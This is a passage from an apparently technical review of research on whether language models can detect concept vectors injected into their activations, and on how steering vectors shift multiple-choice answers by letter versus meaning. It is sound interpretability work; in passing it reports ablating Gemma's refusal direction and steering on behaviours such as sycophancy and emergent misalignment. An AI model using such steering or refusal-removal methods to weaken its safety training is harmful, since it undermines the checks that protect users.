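The rise in "yes" therefore doesn't depend on which concept the researcher injected. It could still come from a model that detects a disturbance without identifying the concept, since that model would also answer "yes" equally often to both vectors. A smaller weakness is that a few unusual vectors could be the most distant from many concepts and so appear often among the mismatches. If those vectors had especially strong effects, they could hide a real gap between matches and mismatches. Using every vector equally often in both roles would prevent this.

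The test is also relevant to how a model names the right concept. In this study, as in Lindsey's, the vector stayed active while the model wrote its answer, which made words about the vector's concept more likely. Sridharan calls this concept leakage. It is unknown whether this leakage explains Claude's correct answers. In a discussion under the post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, Sridharan agreed that the experiments would have to be repeated on Claude to be decisive.

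### How to match the starting preference

A matched-prior control applies the lesson of the pull towards zero to any yes-or-no experiment:

1. Ask the target question and a large set of unrelated questions without the intervention, in the same prompt format, and record D for each.
2. Pick controls whose D is close to the target's, or fit a line that predicts D′ from D across all of them. Pairing works whatever the shape of the relationship. A line uses more of the data but misleads if the relationship is curved.
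3. Include questions that start at "yes", at "no" and near even. With one sign alone, k and b are hard to tell apart, and on a near-even question the shift is almost entirely b.
4. Apply the same vector at the same layer and strength to every question, and measure the shifts in logits. Repeat this for each setting, because k and b can change with it.
5. Subtract the predicted shift from the target's shift. Compare the remainder with the errors that the same prediction makes on unrelated questions left out of the fit.

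*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for measuring the shifts in logits. If a model represents a concept as a direction, adding m times that direction adds a fixed multiple of m to the log-odds, whatever the input. The derivation predicts a plain push with k = 1, so the pull towards zero departs from that prediction.

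No published study of concept injection appears to match its controls to the detection question item by item. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a related study that steers models towards Hindi, instead tunes its control perturbations to change the entropy of the model's next word, a measure of uncertainty, by the same amount as the real intervention.

*Latent Introspection*, the paper that Vogel and three colleagues wrote after Vogel's post, comes closest to accounting for the starting preference. Its control questions fall into groups by starting probability: 16 at about 0% "yes", 8 at about 100%, 6 debatable ones at about 50% ("Does pineapple belong on pizza?") and 4 that the model tends to get wrong ("Do snakes have eyelids?"). With the prompt that explained how introspection might work, injections raised the probability of "yes" on the detection question from 0.8% to 39.9%, or by 4.4 logits. The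 debatable questions moved by at most 8 percentage points, and those that started near 0% or 100% barely moved.

These groups are enough to test the general explanations. If the debatable questions start near even, 8 points is a push of about 0.3 logits. The rest of the 4.4 logits would have to come from a loss of confidence, with k at about 0.15. A question that started at 99.99% "yes" would then fall to about 85%, but the firm "yes" questions showed no such drop. Random vectors of the same length also left the detection question nearly unchanged, with an average rise of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

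The questions that the model often gets wrong are harder to dismiss. They moved by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they moved more than the detection question did. A question about snakes' eyelids has nothing to do with injected thoughts, so some questions must be easy to move for reasons that a single k and b cannot capture. How far they moved in logits depends on where they started. A rise of 25.8 points is about 1.1 logits if it is centred on 50%, but 3.6 logits if it begins at 1%. With only four such questions, we can't tell whether the detection question is just another question that is easy to move.

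### Steering switched off before the answer

Vogel replied to Sridharan in the comments under *Introspection or entropy?*. Sridharan's code steers every position after the injection point, including those where the model writes its answer, while Vogel switches the vector off before the question. Vogel argues that switching it off greatly reduces the noise in the logits and prevents the vector from supplying the concept's name directly.

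Vogel also points to the prompt that gave the wrong location for the injection, with which "yes" started higher but rose less. Converted to logits, the results for the "cat" vector look like this:

| Prompt and question | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Starting D | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, short prompt | 0.15% | 0.52% | −6.5 | +1.3 |
| Detection, filler text | 0.02% | 4.2% | −8.5 | +5.4 |
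| Detection, explanation, right location | 0.76% | 53.1% | −4.9 | +5.0 |
| Detection, explanation, wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | −3.4 | +2.1 |
| Unrelated questions, explanation | 0.001% | 0.005% | −11.5 | about +1.6 |

The smaller shift with the wrong-location prompt is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a pull towards zero predicts that a question starting closer to zero will move less. With the same k for both prompts, the wrong-location prompt should have moved 69% as far as the accurate one, but it moved 43% as far. A loss of confidence could therefore account for the direction of the difference and part of its size, and only the remainder needs another explanation.

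Meaningless Latin filler shifted the logits slightly more than the explanation of introspection did, even though the final "yes" rate was only 4% with the filler and 53% with the explanation. The explanation mainly raised the model's starting preference for "yes". Both long prompts also gave the researcher many more tokens to steer than the short one, which may be why their shifts were so much larger.

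Even so, a pull towards zero cannot explain all the results in the table. That pull would have moved the unrelated questions furthest, because they started furthest from zero, but they moved less than a third as far as the detection question under the same prompt.

Vogel considers it stronger evidence that the model can identify the concept after the steering has stopped. *Latent Introspection* gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its preferred number from a layer just below the output. Under the best of 24 prompts, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time after an injection of "programming", and "death" 89% of the time after an injection of "death". A general push or loss of confidence could not make the chosen number follow the injected concept. But the model never identified "cats" or "bread", the two concepts behind the rises in "yes" in Vogel's post.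 A large shift toward "yes" evidently does not require the model to identify the injected concept, which agrees with Sridharan's mismatch test.

The added control groups also changed one of Vogel's earlier conclusions. The post had reported that Qwen could detect "emergent misalignment", the broad bad behaviour that a model can acquire from narrow training. When Vogel replaced part of the model's stored record of the conversation with that of a misaligned version, "yes" rose from 0.76% to 6.0% on the detection question. On the firm "no" questions it rose only from 0.001% to 0.016%, which the post treated as very little. In logits, however, the rise was larger on the firm "no" questions, at about 2.8 compared with 2.1 on the detection question. The later paper found that such interventions moved the debatable questions more than the detection question. Replacing the record moved the debatable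 questions by 11.9 percentage points and the detection question by 0.8. The paper no longer interprets the effect as detection.

In some models, switching off the vector does not remove the pull towards zero either. *Latent Introspection* repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. Without the explanatory text, injections raised "yes" answers to the detection question by 50.5 percentage points. With the text, the model already answered "yes" 97% of the time without an injection, and the reported accuracy of 37.9% implies that injections lowered this to about 73%, even though detecting an injection should not make "yes" less likely.

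## Injection reports in larger models, checked against closely similar questions

Questions about penguins or a flat Earth differ from the detection question in their starting preference, and they also lack its story, in which a researcher can put thoughts into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. In *Latent Introspection*, Vogel and three colleagues accept that their controls don't rule out a diffuse disturbance that happens to affect introspective-sounding questions more than factual ones. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested this possibility in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* by keeping the story and changing what the question was about. Injections produced far more false "yes" answers on several of these questions than on plain factual ones.

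### Twenty factual questions in two very large models

Lederman and Mahowald tested two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's prompt, added 771 common nouns to his 50 words, and injected all 821 concepts at a range of layers and strengths. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, graded the answers. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model did so without an injection. The restriction to coherent answers matters most for late layers, where strong injections made nearly all of Llama's answers incoherent.

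They then asked 20 factual and personal questions under injections of the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. With 15 layers and five strengths, this gave 15,000 answers per model. Without an injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions and Llama to 19. Under injection, "yes" stayed below 1% on 14 of Qwen's 18 and on all but one of Llama's 19. Llama's exception was "Do snakes have eyelids?", which reached 11.2%. This question is also one of the few whose answers injections shifted easily in *Latent Introspection*.

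These rates are averages over all 15 layers, whereas the 53.9% comes from the best layer. Qwen's 2.9% average for the snake question could come from a rate of 43% at one layer and zero at the others. The average for the penguin question was 0.1%, so the rate cannot have exceeded about 1.5% at any layer.

The few questions that started at "yes" moved the other way. Under injection, Qwen answered "yes" 54.0% of the time when asked whether it could remember previous conversations, and 51.5% of the time when asked whether a household fire could destroy a diamond. A loss of confidence would produce these near-even rates, whereas a push towards "yes" would have left both answers at "yes". However, Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so the starting preferences may have been weak.

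They also applied the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. On the factual questions, injections left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level in most layers. On the detection question, injections multiplied the ratio by a million to a trillion (an increase of 14 to 28 logits), even on trials where the model went on to answer "no". In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the final logits had risen equally on both kinds of question. A general push toward "yes" on every yes-or-no question therefore cannot explain these larger models' reports.

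### The same story with a different question

Lederman and Mahowald kept the prompt's even split between real and control trials but replaced the claim. In one version, the researcher could give the model hands that it could feel. In another, Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half the trials. They also showed the model a transcript of the experiment with a different model and asked whether that model had received an injection.

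| Question asked under injection | "Yes" answers from Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | up to 53.9% |
| Did the other model receive an injected thought? | about as many at many layers |
| Do you have hands you can feel right now? | 29% at one setting |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | up to 16.3% |
| Do penguins live at the North Pole? | 0.1% on average |

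Without an injection, Qwen always answered the cow question correctly. The injected model also has no information about what anyone did to the other model, so its "yes" about that model is a guess at best. An injection evidently makes Qwen more likely to accept any strange claim in this kind of prompt, an effect that barely showed up on twenty ordinary questions.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that the absurd claims gained much less than the true one. They compare the cow question with detection rates of 30% to 60%, and suggest that the push depends on how plausible the claim is. But an implausible claim also starts with a lower probability of "yes", so the same push produces fewer "yes" answers. Suppose that both questions started at one "yes" in 1,000, too few to notice. The cow question would then have risen by about 5.3 logits and the detection question by about 7.1, so about three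 quarters of the detection question's rise would be common to both. If the cow question started lower still, the common part would be larger. This conversion is rough because the rates are averages over concepts that differ greatly in how easily the model detects them.

### A changed interpretation of the third-person control

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald relied on the layers, about 25% to 35% of the way up, where Qwen and Llama reported injections into themselves clearly more often than into the other model. Because the injection was the same in both cases, they took the gap as evidence of direct access, meaning that the model draws on its own internal state rather than only inferring an answer from the prompt.

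They have since lost confidence in this argument. The third-person prompt quoted a whole conversation, which made it much longer than the first-person one. When they wrote similarly long prompts about a conversation with Qwen itself, ending in questions such as "Has the researcher injected a thought into you?", Qwen's detection rate in the early layers fell to roughly the third-person level. The gap apparently came from the prompt's length or the quoted transcript.

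Lederman and Mahowald next tried a short third-person prompt, in which Qwen had to detect thoughts injected into another speaker called Chat. Qwen made far more false reports about Chat than about the model in the long transcript, but often still significantly fewer than about itself. The remaining gap supports direct access, but it depends on an unusual dialogue format, and they treat it with caution after seeing how much changing the prompt could alter the results.

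Another of their experiments is harder to explain as a push towards "yes". They replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, so it began by saying "Blood." for no apparent reason. An undisturbed Qwen, shown a transcript in which another model did this, judged 58% of the time that someone had injected a thought into that model. When they injected "blood" into Qwen itself, the figure fell as low as 34%. A push towards "yes" would have raised it, and a loss of confidence would have brought it closer to 50%. It probably fell because the word no longer seemed out of place to a model already steered towards blood.

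In the first person, the same change raised Qwen's detection rate, and there were still no false reports without an injection. This counts against another explanation, that the steered model detects only a mismatch between the text and what it would now expect to read. Putting the concept into the text should have reduced that mismatch and made detection rarer. Llama's results are less clear, because injection modestly raised its third-person "yes" answers from 29%. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models can detect an injection at some layers, and the evidence for Qwen supports them. But the raw rate of 53.9% overstates the ability, because it includes the push toward "yes" that also appeared in the questions about the cow and the other model.

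### "Apple" as a default answer

When the models claimed to detect an injection, they usually named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", and this share often exceeded 85% at layers 20 to 35 and the higher strengths, where Qwen's first-person advantage was largest.

Qwen strongly prefers the word "apple" even without injection. It gives "apple" a probability of 96.9% when asked to "Name a word" and 68% when asked to "Say a word, any word". An open question can therefore have a default answer, as a two-way question does. Here the injection makes Qwen say "yes", the sentence then requires a noun, and Qwen gives its default. The default even affected the factual control. "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" was the only one of Qwen's 18 questions on which "yes" rose substantially, to 22.7%, although none of the ten injected concepts was a fruit.

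The timing of the answers fits this explanation. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for injections at layer 35. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed to detect it about as often as before but named the right concept much less often, especially after injections in the middle and late layers. Much of its success at naming had therefore come from the injection steering the words of the answer. Even when the injection continued through the answer, Qwen named the right concept on every repetition in only 9 of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength.

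Llama fits the pattern less well. "Apple" was also its most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, but it gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering itself may make "apple" more likely, so an untouched model's preferences do not always predict its default under an intervention.

### How an injection switches off "no" in Gemma 3

Varying the question shows which answers change but not why. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the process in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer Google model. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and divided them into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 it detected less often.

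They first tested whether vectors are detected only because they point in a "say yes" direction. They computed the direction that separates the average detected vector from the average undetected one, and split each vector into its part along this direction and the rest. If detection depended only on this direction, swapping that part between the two groups would swap their detection rates, and swapping the rest would change nothing. Both swaps changed the rates. For detected concepts, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0% when they received the part along the direction from an undetected concept, and to 44.4% when they received the rest. For undetected concepts, the corresponding swaps raised the rate from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%.

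A second test used opposite vectors. If a vector works by pushing towards "yes", its negative should push towards "no". Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, once with each sign. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times, compared with 3.2% for pairs of undetected concepts. This result rules out only one of the two kinds of default shift, a fixed "yes" direction. A loss of confidence could still produce it, since that need not depend on the vector's sign.

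To find the components involved, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into many separate features. They looked for features that raise "No" relative to "Yes" and called the 200 strongest "gates". Many of these are most active when there is no injection and weaken when a vector is added in either direction. Far more features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", suppress the gates. Each responds to a disturbance in a particular direction. Some are specific to a topic, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of subject.

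The interventions support this order of events. Resetting the gates to their values from a run without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Resetting the 200 features that most promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. An injection therefore makes Gemma say "yes" mainly by switching off the gates that normally make it say "no".

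The reverse experiment shows how much the model's reports depend on this default. When Macar and colleagues copied the gates' weakened values into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of them. Anything else that weakened the gates would produce the same report, so their values alone cannot show whether an injection has taken place. Whether the whole circuit detects injections depends on the evidence carriers and on whether the gates also weaken when the question is about something else. Many gates correspond to text that comes before or within negative answers, so they may also support "no" on ordinary questions. Recording the gates during an injection while the model answers whether the Earth is flat would test this.

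The firm "no" comes from training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed a detection on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers gave no information about whether an injection had occurred. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, false reports fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. At the preceding stage, injections made "yes" 11.5 percentage points less common, whereas a general push towards "yes" would have made it more common.

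Weakening the default can make a model's detection seem to improve more than it has. Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests in Gemma, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that refusal training suppresses true detection. The rates after removal give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. The rates before removal give nearly the same value if the underlying rate of false reports was 1 in 1,000 rather than zero. The whole improvement could therefore be a change of criterion, with the model more likely to report what it could already distinguish.

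They obtained a cleaner gain by training a single vector and adding it on every trial, whether or not they also injected a concept. On concepts not used in training, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false reports. Although the vector was constant, its effect on the answer depended on whether a concept had been injected, because the layers after it still treated the two kinds of trial differently.

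### Injected concepts in models that also see images

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked the same Gemma model unrelated questions with injections at layer 37. Their main experiment covered six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They showed each model a plain gray image, injected a concept while it wrote its answer, and asked what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

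Gemma reported 44.7% of concept injections and none of 150 random directions of the same relative strength. In 972 trials without an injection, it made three false reports. On 100 factual questions whose right answer is "no", the injections never produced a "yes". If any disturbance of that size were enough to weaken Gemma's "no", random directions should also have produced reports. But as with Lindsey's control, the factual questions show only that no answer flipped, and the gates could have weakened without flipping any.

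The other models show how differently a high detection rate can arise:

| Model | Reports a concept injection | Reports a random direction | False reports without injection | Names the concept | Names it when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
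| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 5.3% | no usable answers |

The last column is a control for the content of the answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the same vectors but used a prompt that didn't mention injected thoughts and only asked the model to name what it saw and then give the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the concept nearly ten times as often when asked about injected thoughts as it did with the control prompt, so ordinary steering of its words cannot explain most of its correct names. Qwen3-VL-8B reported more injections than Gemma, but it named the concept less often when asked about injected thoughts than with the control prompt.

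Qwen3-VL's 61% for concept vectors is still far above its 9% for random directions, so its reports depend on some property of concept vectors. That property may just be a stronger effect on the model, because directions of equal length can differ greatly in their impact. Concept injections did not raise "yes" on the factual questions in any of the six models, but those questions lacked the story about injected thoughts, so they could not have revealed the kind of push that made Qwen3-235B answer "yes" about the cow. In LLaVA, reports were almost as common for random directions as for concepts, which suggests a response to disturbance in general.

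Some models reported injected thoughts when nothing had been injected. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, Gemma made such false reports on 93% of pictures of objects. It named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL3.5-8B made false reports on 150 of 151 images under the original prompt. Gemma's low rate of false reports under that prompt therefore depends on the wording of the question as much as on the model.

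A picture of something unrelated to the injected concept also suppressed true reports. Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and the share of trials in which it detected the concept, named it and did not claim to see it fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. The injection and the question stayed the same, so the rest of the prompt must have changed how far the injection moved the answer. An unrelated question asked with a blank image may therefore be a poor control for a detection question asked with a photograph.

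### A prompt that imitates an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raised a related objection to the choice of control trials. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only that something is odd will get a perfect score for detecting injections. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations alone and fills the prompt with statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi".

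The models first had to choose between two answers, an injected thought or nothing. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary control trials, reported 10.9% of real injections, and called 48.5% of the gaslight trials injections. In gaslight trials, the prompt openly tries to plant a thought. Evidently, a model can make no false reports in ordinary conversation and still report an injection when there was none. With only two answers, however, "injected" arguably describes a gaslight prompt better than "nothing" does.

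A version with three answers removes this ambiguity, because the model can say that the researcher manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What actually happened | Answers "nothing" | Answers "injection" | Answers "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

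Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to its activations. But comparing different answers within one type of trial mixes the model's ability to distinguish the cases with its bias toward one answer. Comparing the rate of the same answer across trial types is more informative. Llama answered "injection" on 40.2% of real injections and 17.3% of gaslight trials, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, so it may have had some ability to tell them apart. The evidence for this is weak because the rate for real injections has a standard deviation of 14.6 points, and the researchers reported results from the layer and strength at which the model did best. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed no such ability when the researchers worded the question as a plain instruction, answering "injection" on 28.9% of real injections and 30.9%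 of gaslight trials.

Gemma's result needs a similar qualification, because Singh and colleagues compared an injection that the model rarely detected with a very obvious prompt. Their best detection rate was 10.9%, at layer 8, whereas Macar and colleagues and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues both obtained rates of about 40% or more at layer 37. Singh and colleagues also tried layers 32 and 40, so their prompt or their vectors probably suited Gemma less well.

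Singh and colleagues' broader argument does not depend on these rates. They reserve "introspection" for a model that represents its own state as a state, and note that a much simpler mechanism could pass every test of accuracy. Suppose that an injection makes an activation unusually large, and that a feature responding to large activations raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The reports would be reliable even if the model did not represent its own state as a state. To find out whether this is happening, they propose examining large activations that occur without an intervention, and interventions that leave the size of the activations unchanged.

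## Steering towards an answer's letter or towards its meaning

The injection studies mostly used yes-or-no questions. Many steering studies instead offer two written answers labelled A and B, and measure how far a vector moves the model towards the answer that shows some behaviour. A default shift can then be a push towards one of the letters. Researchers can detect this by giving the same answers different letters.

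### Contrastive activation addition

Much of this work uses contrastive activation addition, a method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They steered two Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, they collected between 290 and 1,000 questions with two answers each. For example, one question asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection, and answer A gives a tip while answer B declines to help.

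They made each vector in the usual way from pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair had the same question, one followed by the letter of the matching answer and the other by the letter of the non-matching answer. They recorded the activations at that letter and added the resulting vector at every position after the prompt. To score a vector, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 50 new questions in the same format.

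The two texts in each pair differ only in their last letter, so the difference between their activations must include the difference between "A" and "B". When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, they could always separate them by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the model. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10 of 32.

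Balancing the letters should remove the unwanted difference between them from the average. If A is the matching answer in half of the pairs and B in the other half, that difference is added as often as it is subtracted, so it cancels. Some researchers also balance the letters in the test. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a paper on a newer steering method, averages its multiple-choice results over three random assignments of A and B.

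### Questions that are easier to steer towards one letter

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They balanced the answer letters, as well as "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers, and still found a bias.

They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the logit difference between the matching and the non-matching answer, and fitted a straight line, whose slope is their measure of steerability. A slope of 1 means that each unit of the vector adds 1 logit in favour of the behaviour. The slope leaves out the starting preference and any effect that the vector and its negative share equally, such as the loss of confidence that any disturbance would cause.

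The slopes varied greatly between questions. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector moved the answer the wrong way. The slope often depended on whether the matching answer was labelled A or B. A dataset about accepting changes to one's goals was easier to steer towards B, and one about knowing that one is a language model was easier to steer towards A. There was a general lean towards "Yes" over "No", but none towards either letter. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

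With two letters, the effect of the behaviour is easy to separate from the push. Let e be the slope due to the behaviour and b a push towards A. Then

slope when the matching answer is A = e + b
slope when the matching answer is B = e − b

The average of the two slopes is e, and half of their difference is b. Suppose the slope is −0.5 on questions where A matches the behaviour and 1.5 on questions where B matches. Then e, the effect of the behaviour, is 0.5, and b, the push towards the letter B, is 1. The average alone would correctly show a positive effect, but it would not show that the vector moved half of the answers the wrong way.

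Balancing the training pairs evidently does not guarantee that the later layers respond equally to the vector whichever letter each answer has. Tan and colleagues add that correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter would not help either, because it would change the starting preference but not the slope.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They also made vectors from seven types of prompt, some with the answer appended, as in the original method, and others with only instructions or examples that encouraged the behaviour. All seven types worked about equally well, yet the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from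 0.86 to an almost unrelated 0.07. A good score on such questions therefore doesn't identify one direction as the behaviour's representation.

### The same vector with the letters reassigned

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a steering vector once, froze it, and changed only how the answers were written. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer.

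The prompt gave the scenario and three options: A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. For each pair of labels, Gao and colleagues took scenarios that matched in setting and behaviour but differed in label, and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. The average difference in activation between "expected" and "taboo" scenarios gave one vector, and the other two pairs of labels gave two more. Gao and colleagues kept the lettering the same, unlike Tan and colleagues, so each vector could contain both the meaning of the label and the letter the model was about to give. They tested these vectors in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three-quarters of the way through the layers.

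In one of the tests, A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The vector from taboo to expected should now raise A relative to B if it follows the meaning, but should still raise C relative to A if it follows the old letters. Averaged over the three vectors and four models, the change was 3.00 logits along the old letters and −0.33 along the meaning. Under the original lettering, where the two predictions are the same, the change was 4.63. All three figures are net of the effect of random vectors of the same length.

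| A / B / C stand for | Change along the old letters | Change along the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Average of all six | 3.60 | 1.02 |

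The negative values arise because a push towards C and away from A makes "expected" less likely whenever A stands for it, not because the vector reverses the meaning. Averaging the six rows removes this side effect, because every letter then stands for every meaning equally often. If the vector only pushed towards a letter, the last column would average zero, and if it only affected meaning, the middle column would. The two averages add up to 4.62, close to the 4.63 measured under the original lettering, so about 78% of the original effect followed the letters and 22% followed the meaning.

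A single remapping can hide a vector's effect on meaning. Exchanging A and C, the obvious check, gave a change of only 0.02 along the meaning, because the vector's push towards the letters happened to cancel its effect on meaning.

The effect of meaning was easier to see when Gao and colleagues replaced the letters with made-up words, telling the model, for example, that "dax" meant taboo and "wug" meant expected. The vector then favoured the right meaning by 4.71 standard deviations (calculated across test pairs), compared with 4.94 for the original letters and 0.00 with A and C exchanged. However, the key listed the three meanings in their original order, which may have contributed to the result.

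Gao and colleagues' results show the same pattern for contrastive activation addition and for a version of inference-time intervention, which adds directions to selected attention heads. In the three models where the latter worked under the original lettering, the change under that lettering was 7.54 logits. Averaged over all six letterings, the change was 6.7 logits along the old letters and only 0.6 along the meaning.

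### Letters separated from rows

In those tests, A was always in the first row of the list and C in the last, so a push towards the last row would have looked the same as a push towards C. Tan and colleagues' A/B questions have the same ambiguity.

Gao and colleagues therefore combined six assignments of meanings, three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, giving 108 conditions for each vector and test pair. In one condition, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the rows run Z, X, Y. The vector from taboo to expected should raise X over Y if it follows the meaning. It should raise Z over X if it follows the label's place in the series, since Z corresponds to C and X to A. It should raise Y, in the last row, over Z, in the first, if it follows row position.

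| Model | Along the meaning | Along the letter or its counterpart | Along the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The answer's letter had a larger effect than its row in all four models, and a larger effect than its meaning in three. Most of the letter's effect was specific to A, B and C. In Mistral, it fell from 4.7 logits with A/B/C to 1.0 with X/Y/Z and 0.3 with numbers. Some of the effect therefore carried over from C to Z, but Gao and colleagues do not claim that the models represent an abstract "third option".

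The models might have misunderstood the new letterings, so the researchers asked them directly which label stood for which meaning and kept only the 62 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and label set that passed. The models were still weak at the task, answering correctly 47% to 51% of the time before steering, against 33% for guessing. But the letter also outweighed the meaning on the 309 pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six A/B/C letterings, so a failure to understand the question does not explain the result.

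### How the letter effect arises

The result depends heavily on the layer. Gao and colleagues made vectors at four depths and scaled them to the same length. They then measured how far each moved the difference between two answers' probabilities, where 0.1 is 10 percentage points:

| Depth | Original lettering | Along the old letters, five new letterings | Along the meaning, five new letterings |
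|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

At 50% of the model's depth, the vector moved the answer about twice as far towards the meaning as towards the old letters. At 75%, almost none of the movement followed the meaning. This change doesn't show in the original-lettering column, where the scores at 50% and 62.5% are practically the same.

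Most steering is done nearer the middle of the model than in the NormBank tests, which were at 75% depth. Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 of 32. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers by their effect on A/B questions, and these were 35% to 52% of the way up in three models but 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. The letter's large share in the NormBank tests is therefore probably higher than in typical steering experiments.

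The effect of steering also depends on where the activation is recorded. When Gao and colleagues recorded it at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the effect along the old letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Scaling the vector up to its former length did not restore the effect. This makes sense, because the text up to that point does not show which letter will stand for which meaning. The earlier vector did not steer towards the meaning either. Its effect along the meaning fell from 0.017 to 0.007 and the answers hardly changed, so the vector was nearly useless for steering.

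That leaves experimenters with a dilemma. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares token positions and finds the strongest steering signal at the last token of the prompt. But by that point the model has already processed the options and can prepare to answer with a particular letter.

Gao and colleagues also looked for the part of the vector that carries the letter effect:

1. They computed gradients, the directions in which a small change to the activation most increases one letter's score relative to another's.
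2. They found a few perpendicular directions, between 4 and 16 depending on the model, that together captured at least 90% of these gradients. These directions span a small subspace of the thousands of dimensions in an activation.
3. They split the steering vector into the part inside this subspace and the rest, and steered with each part separately.

The part inside made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect along the old letters. The rest made up 84.6% of the squared length and kept 1.0% of the effect.

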